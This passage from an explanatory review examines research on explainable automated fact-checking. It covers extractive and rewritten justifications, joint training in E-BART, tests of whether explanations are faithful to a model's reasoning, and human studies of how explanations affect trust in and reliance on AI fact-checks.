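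In a second test, annotators guessed the verdict from the explanation. They were right slightly less often with the edited explanations, 27 times out of 60 instead of 31 on LIAR-PLUS, and 33 instead of 36 on PUBHEALTH. These differences are too small to mean much, but they don't suggest that the edited versions explain the verdict better.

One of the paper's examples shows how editing can go wrong. It concerns a rumour that Muslim men had fired on hikers in a Californian park. One extracted sentence reported that there was no evidence of a crime by any of the men the police had detained. Editing and paraphrasing produced a fluent sentence, but it said there was no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", who were the supposed victims.

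#### Extracting and rewriting

Russo and colleagues compared the options more systematically, testing 960 combinations of dataset, extraction method, language model, training and decoding. They first dropped the claims for which LIAR-PLUS substitutes the article's last five sentences for a justification, as it does for the oil-spill claim, because they judged these substitutes too poor. This left 6,451 PolitiFact claims, about half the original number, to which they added 1,838 from the British site Full Fact.

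The best method on the PolitiFact claims first extracts the sentences most similar to the claim, keeping their original order. A fine-tuned Pegasus model then rewrites them, using the claim as context. This method scored 26.1 on ROUGE-2, against 15.8 for extraction alone. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 9.7, so rewriting improved on extraction only when the model had been trained on examples.

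Some of that 26.1 ROUGE score probably reflects style. Russo and colleagues kept the sentences that announce the verdict, and PolitiFact's justifications usually open by repeating the claim. A model can gain ROUGE points by copying both patterns without explaining anything. The model sometimes wrote "we rate this statement as false" about a true claim. Russo and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and their method still needs a finished article.

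### Joint training brings small and uneven gains

Kotonya and Toni dropped joint training without testing it. Brand, Roitero and colleagues (2021) tested it in *E-BART*, using a model that writes its explanations. They built the model on BART, a language model that can both classify and generate text, and trained it on FEVER, a dataset of claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The explanations in the training data came from GPT-3, not from journalists.

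For comparison, they trained two separate BART models, one for verdicts and one for explanations. The joint model gave the right verdict for 78.2% of claims and the separate verdict model for 78.9%. The explanation scores were nearly the same. Joint training therefore did little harm on this dataset, but it did not reproduce the small improvement in verdict prediction from the 2020 paper.

Brand and colleagues then tested whether a joint model's verdicts and explanations were more consistent with each other than those of separate models. They trained another model to predict the verdict from a claim and its explanation, and counted the system's outputs as consistent if this prediction matched the system's own verdict. The outputs were consistent for 86.8% of claims with the joint model and 85.8% with the separate models.

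Brand and colleagues report only one trained model of each kind, and memory limits forced them to use different batch sizes, which could explain a gap of only one point. The separate models' high score is more informative. Their outputs agreed 86% of the time even though they shared no training signal, presumably because both were usually right about the same evidence.

JustiLM offers the strongest support for joint training. Zeng and Gao report that a version trained to predict verdicts as well as generate explanations improves verdict prediction "with large margins", possibly because the model learns from only a few examples, so explanations add more information than they would in a large dataset such as FEVER.

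#### The study with readers

Brand and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people judge claims. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One group saw only the 52 claims, half true and half false, and another saw the same claims with E-BART's explanations. Ten people in each group judged each claim.

| Individual judgements | Claim only | Claim and explanation |
|---|---|---|
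| False claims judged false | 138 of 260 | 167 of 260 |
| True claims judged true | 226 of 260 | 213 of 260 |
| Correct in total | 364 of 520 (70%) | 380 of 520 (73%) |

The majority of the ten judged 43 claims correctly without explanations and 47 with them. Brand and colleagues call both improvements statistically significant (and give the second individual figure as 74%), but the counts don't support this. In a simple comparison of two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 364 and 380 about one time in four.

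It is much clearer that the explanations made people more sceptical of true and false claims alike. People who saw explanations answered "true" 306 times instead of 348, and chance would produce a shift that large less than one time in a hundred. They believed 29 fewer false claims and rejected 13 more true ones. This helped on balance in this study because people had started out too trusting and half the claims were false. If most of the claims were true, it could do more harm than good.

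*A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Roitero, Soprano and Demartini, 2022), a longer version of the work, again reports more scepticism and describes E-BART's explanations as "competitive with ground truth explanations".

### A convincing explanation may not be the model's own

Guo and colleagues object that better writing can't make the explanations from models like the 2020 one faithful. In their view, a good justification reflects the model's reasoning, whether or not the verdict is correct.

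The 2020 training method works against this, because the model learns to select the same sentences whatever verdict it gives. If a claim is false and the model rates it mostly true, the training still rewards the model for selecting the sentences that show the claim to be false. With a verdict score of 0.323, this must have happened often. Atanasova and colleagues themselves suspected a "potential mismatch" between the sentences they trained the model to select and the parts of the article that matter for its verdicts.

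An experiment by Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein indicates how large the mismatch may be. They trained a model only to predict verdicts, then used its gradients (how much the output changes when an input word changes slightly) to find the six sentences that most affected each verdict. Those sentences overlapped with the journalists' justifications slightly less (7.6 on ROUGE-2) than the first six sentences of each article did (8.3), and much less than the six that the joint model selected (12.4). Gradients are a noisy measure, as they acknowledge, so part of the gap may come from the method.

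At test time, E-BART writes the explanation first and computes the verdict from the end of that text, so a different explanation could lead to a different verdict, which was not possible in the 2020 model. But E-BART still has access to the evidence when it computes the verdict, so the verdict may depend little on the explanation. The judge test can't settle this because it measures only whether the explanation and verdict agree.

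A test of faithfulness has to change something, such as the input, and look at the effect. Guo and colleagues describe studies that did this for attention weights, which show how strongly a model weighs each word and which some systems present as explanations. Researchers could remove some words with high weights without changing the prediction, and some words with low weights were crucial to it.

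Atanasova, Augenstein and others developed tests for written explanations in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In one, a program changes the model's answer by inserting words into the input. If the new explanation doesn't mention those words, it has left out something that affected the answer. The test can expose an unfaithful explanation, but passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

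A simple equivalent for the 2020 model would be to delete the four selected sentences from the article and see whether the verdict changes. Atanasova and colleagues did not report such a test. An unchanged verdict would need careful interpretation, because fact-check articles repeat themselves and the remaining sentences might contain the same facts.

The problem is different for the article-writing systems of 2026. Truong and Tian's system gets its verdict from the fact-checkers, so it has no reasoning of its own about the verdict for the article to report, but the article can still misrepresent its sources. Their program repairs the format of citations but does not check whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it.

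## Do explanations make people trust an automated fact check?

People prefer an automated fact check that comes with an explanation, and they find written explanations useful. But in the most direct experiment so far, explanations made little difference to how much people trusted the system or how often they followed its advice.

### Where the claim comes from

The 2020 paper doesn't claim that explanations increase trust, and its human studies didn't measure trust. A year later, Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein made the claim in the abstract of *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, writing that fact-checking systems "become more trustworthy when human-readable explanations accompany the veracity labels". They cited no evidence for this, and their annotators didn't rate trust either.

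The word "trustworthy" also blurs the distinctions between trusting a system (an attitude), relying on it (a behaviour) and its deserving trust. People sometimes rely on things they don't much trust because they are short of time. Whether a system deserves trust depends on how often its verdicts are right. Adding an explanation to a finished verdict can change how much people trust the system and rely on it, but it can't make the verdict more accurate. At best it helps the reader notice when the verdict is wrong.

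Augenstein (2021) argues in her higher doctoral thesis, *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, that a fact-checking model predicts how a claim stands against the documents it has been given, not the "irrefutable, objective truth". The model can't detect whether important counter-evidence is missing. Users therefore have to examine how it reached its prediction, and explanations should help them do so. On this view, a good explanation will sometimes rightly lower a reader's trust. Augenstein also notes that EU legislation requires explanations from models used in decision-making.

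The 2020 model doesn't fit this argument well. Augenstein acknowledges that working from finished articles is "a simplified setting", and that drawing an explanation from a model's inner layers would be better but "extremely challenging". She still counts the summary as an explanation of the model's verdict, on the grounds that it justifies the fact check. But the summary may not be faithful to how the model reached its verdict, so a user who wanted to examine the prediction would learn little from it.

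### What professional fact-checkers want explained

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists for about an hour each. Three worked in Poland and the others in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Ireland, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India.

Most of them cared little about how a tool worked if it only helped them find claims to check, since its mistakes did little harm. If a tool gave verdicts, they wanted to see which sources it had used and which passages had led to the verdict, so that they could check both. They also wanted to know how it had searched, in terms a journalist would understand. One American trainer had used a tool whose makers explained it in a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she thought no journalist would follow. Seven of the ten wanted to know where a system came from, particularly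 what data its developers had trained it on.

The most prominent theme in the interviews was replication. Fact-checkers write their articles so that readers can "trace every step that we took", as one Polish interviewee put it. Readers can't do that with the 2020 model's four-sentence explanations, because they include no links or account of how anyone found the evidence.

Confidence scores got a mixed reception. One interviewee asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as a key report coming from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. However, an Indian fact-checker said that in one case, when he was only half sure something was AI-generated, a high score from a detection tool made him more confident, even though it came without reasons.

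They also disagreed about faithfulness. Three would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers, even if it didn't show how the tool worked. The American trainer worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Journalists' own explanations are incomplete too. Several interviewees struggled to describe how they decide on a verdict and mentioned instinct, and some said their articles leave out the false starts. But readers can check a journalist's article by following its links, even if they don't know how the journalist reached the verdict.

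One interviewee argued for explanations on grounds other than trust. He said that if a large company used a tool that labelled posts true or false without explaining why, "it would be censorship".

Warren and colleagues call existing methods "at best, ineffective and, at worst, misleading". They include the 2020 method among those of limited practical use because it needs a finished fact check. Augenstein co-wrote both papers, so she is partly criticising her own work.

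Their judgement also draws on other researchers' experiments. In a 2024 study by Vera Schmitt and others, free-text explanations made laypeople better at identifying false information but did not help journalists. Gionnieve Lim and Simon Perrault tested two other kinds of explanation, one that highlights influential words and one that shows similar examples. Neither changed what laypeople believed about news stories, but both increased overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Neither kind is a written explanation, so this result is only indirect evidence about models like the 2020 one.

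Ten interviews can show what professionals ask for. They can't show whether professionals would trust a system more if they got it.

### An experiment with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), again including Augenstein, tested written explanations on 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, with verdicts from a system built on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model. The verdicts were right for four claims and wrong for four. The system also gave a certainty score, above 50% for half the claims and below 50% for the rest. Participants could click boxes on the same screen to open two evidence documents. They had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

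The researchers made this unusual choice after a pilot study in which they asked people whether each claim was true or false. Participants mostly read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The new question directed participants' attention to the AI, so the experiment probably overstates how much such an AI would matter to someone who has the evidence and plenty of time.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One of the claims was that a windmill could "spin until it falls apart" without generating the energy used to build it. The system rated this false, with a certainty score of 31%. The first group got the reasons for the verdict, which were that the claim misrepresents a quotation and that a turbine on a good site can, within three years, generate as much energy as was used to build it. The second group got an explanation of the system's uncertainty,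 which listed phrases in the evidence that had raised or lowered the score. The third group got one sentence that repeated the verdict and the score.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Trust in the system (10 to 50) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
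| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, but this doesn't prove that explanations are harmless. People with verdict explanations used a wrong verdict in 109 of 276 cases, compared with 98 of 276 for people without explanations. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower with explanations to 12 points higher. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

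Verdict explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad either. With them, participants used right verdicts 36.6 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 37.3 points without any explanation. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The gap was wider with these, at 39.3 points, which fits that expectation, but the differences are too small to count as evidence. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

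Trust was measured with a questionnaire of ten statements, such as "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". The three groups' averages lie within two points of one another on a scale that spans 40. The statistics reported with them are unreliable, because the F and p values for the comparison of the groups don't match, and the correlation between trust and following the AI's advice is positive for all participants together but negative within each group. The averages give no sign of a large effect, but the results don't support a firmer conclusion.

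Participants did find verdict explanations more useful than none, by 0.42 points out of 7. But an explanation may be useful either because it convinces the reader or because it reveals the system's mistakes. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Even when the AI was wrong, participants rated verdict explanations 4.76 on average, above the middle of the scale.

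The explanations' largest effect was on how much people read. Only 55 to 57% of people with an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. Warren and colleagues suggest that people could often decide from the explanation alone, or from the explanation and a single document. This saved effort and did no measurable harm in this experiment. It could do harm if an explanation quotes its evidence selectively, because a reader who doesn't open the documents can't see what was left out. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that readers may find it harder to spot in long or complex documents.

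They also suggest that access to the evidence kept explanations from causing the overreliance that earlier studies had found. This is plausible, since only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, while in earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, just 10 to 28% of people clicked on them. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. Testing that would require another group that saw the explanations without the evidence. Other factors may also explain the result. The explanations referred to specific passages, unlike the general summaries in some earlier studies, and the researchers had edited the explanations for consistency. The system was also wrong half the time, which may have made people more cautious.

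Even participants who opened a document did not necessarily judge it well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge a document's reliability from its style. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

### Preferring an explanation is not the same as trusting the system

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied fact-check labels on social media posts with 291 American adults. The labels came from either an AI or human fact-checkers. Some labels referred to information that contradicted the post, others pointed out suspicious wording, and others gave no explanation. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, a Penn State University article about the study, reports that participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Mengqi Liao,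 the study's first author, says in the article that users preferred some explanation to none. The study's abstract doesn't mention this preference, and the preference doesn't show that explanations increased trust.

According to Liao and colleagues, trust depended on the belief that machines are more objective and precise than people and the belief that they lack human judgement. Participants understood labels that cited evidence better than labels that pointed to wording, but the former were also more likely to make them think of the machine's lack of judgement. The researchers supposed that this belief might lower trust. If it does, a clearer explanation can make people trust an AI less.

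A person's politics can also matter. *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people on fact checks of posts by political influencers. Being open about the fact-checking process reduced the gap between partisans in how credible they found the fact-checker. That is a benefit, though a gap can shrink because one side trusts the fact-checker more or because the other side trusts it less. Attributing the fact check to an AI did not make it more effective.

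### When more trust does harm

Suppose explanations raise the share of a system's verdicts that people accept by 5 percentage points, for right and wrong verdicts alike. If the system is right 90% of the time, then for every 1,000 verdicts people accept 45 more correct ones and 5 more wrong ones. If it is right a third of the time, they accept about 17 more correct verdicts and 33 more wrong ones. The 2020 model, with its verdict score of 0.323, is much closer to the second case. Explanations can also make people more sceptical indiscriminately, as E-BART's did when they made readers doubt both true and false claims.

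More trust could be worthwhile if people underrate a good system. S. Shyam Sundar, one of Liao's co-authors, argues in McVerry's article that AI can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently than humans, "despite what people think". In the 2026 experiment, participants declined to use a correct verdict 27% of the time. Some of that caution was reasonable, since the system often reported low certainty. But even with a good system, explanations would ideally raise trust only in correct verdicts.

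Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that explanations can work in this selective way. They showed 21 online workers pairs of AI-written answers to search questions, one good and one poor, and asked which they trusted more. The workers chose the good answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 when they saw the same pairs with explanations. Some preferred the poor answer even then, often because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. The sample is narrower than it looks, because six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

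These explanations could include truthful warnings, for example that an answer had "no traceable origin", because the researchers had deliberately made some answers poor. A real system could give such warnings only if it could detect its own bad answers.

An ordinary explanation supports the verdict even when the verdict is wrong, as the explanations did in the 2026 experiment. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Chenglei Si and others, in which fluent explanations led people to wrong conclusions. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that AI fact checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative, which is to give the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. That would suit claims that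 PolitiFact rates half true.

The 2020 model's explanations may accidentally help attentive readers notice wrong verdicts. The model learned to select the same sentences whatever its verdict, so its explanation can contradict a verdict that is wrong. Participants in the 2026 experiment were sensitive to inconsistencies between a verdict and its explanation. A model that writes a persuasive case for whatever verdict it has reached gives readers no such warning. The 2020 human studies did not test whether these contradictions help readers.
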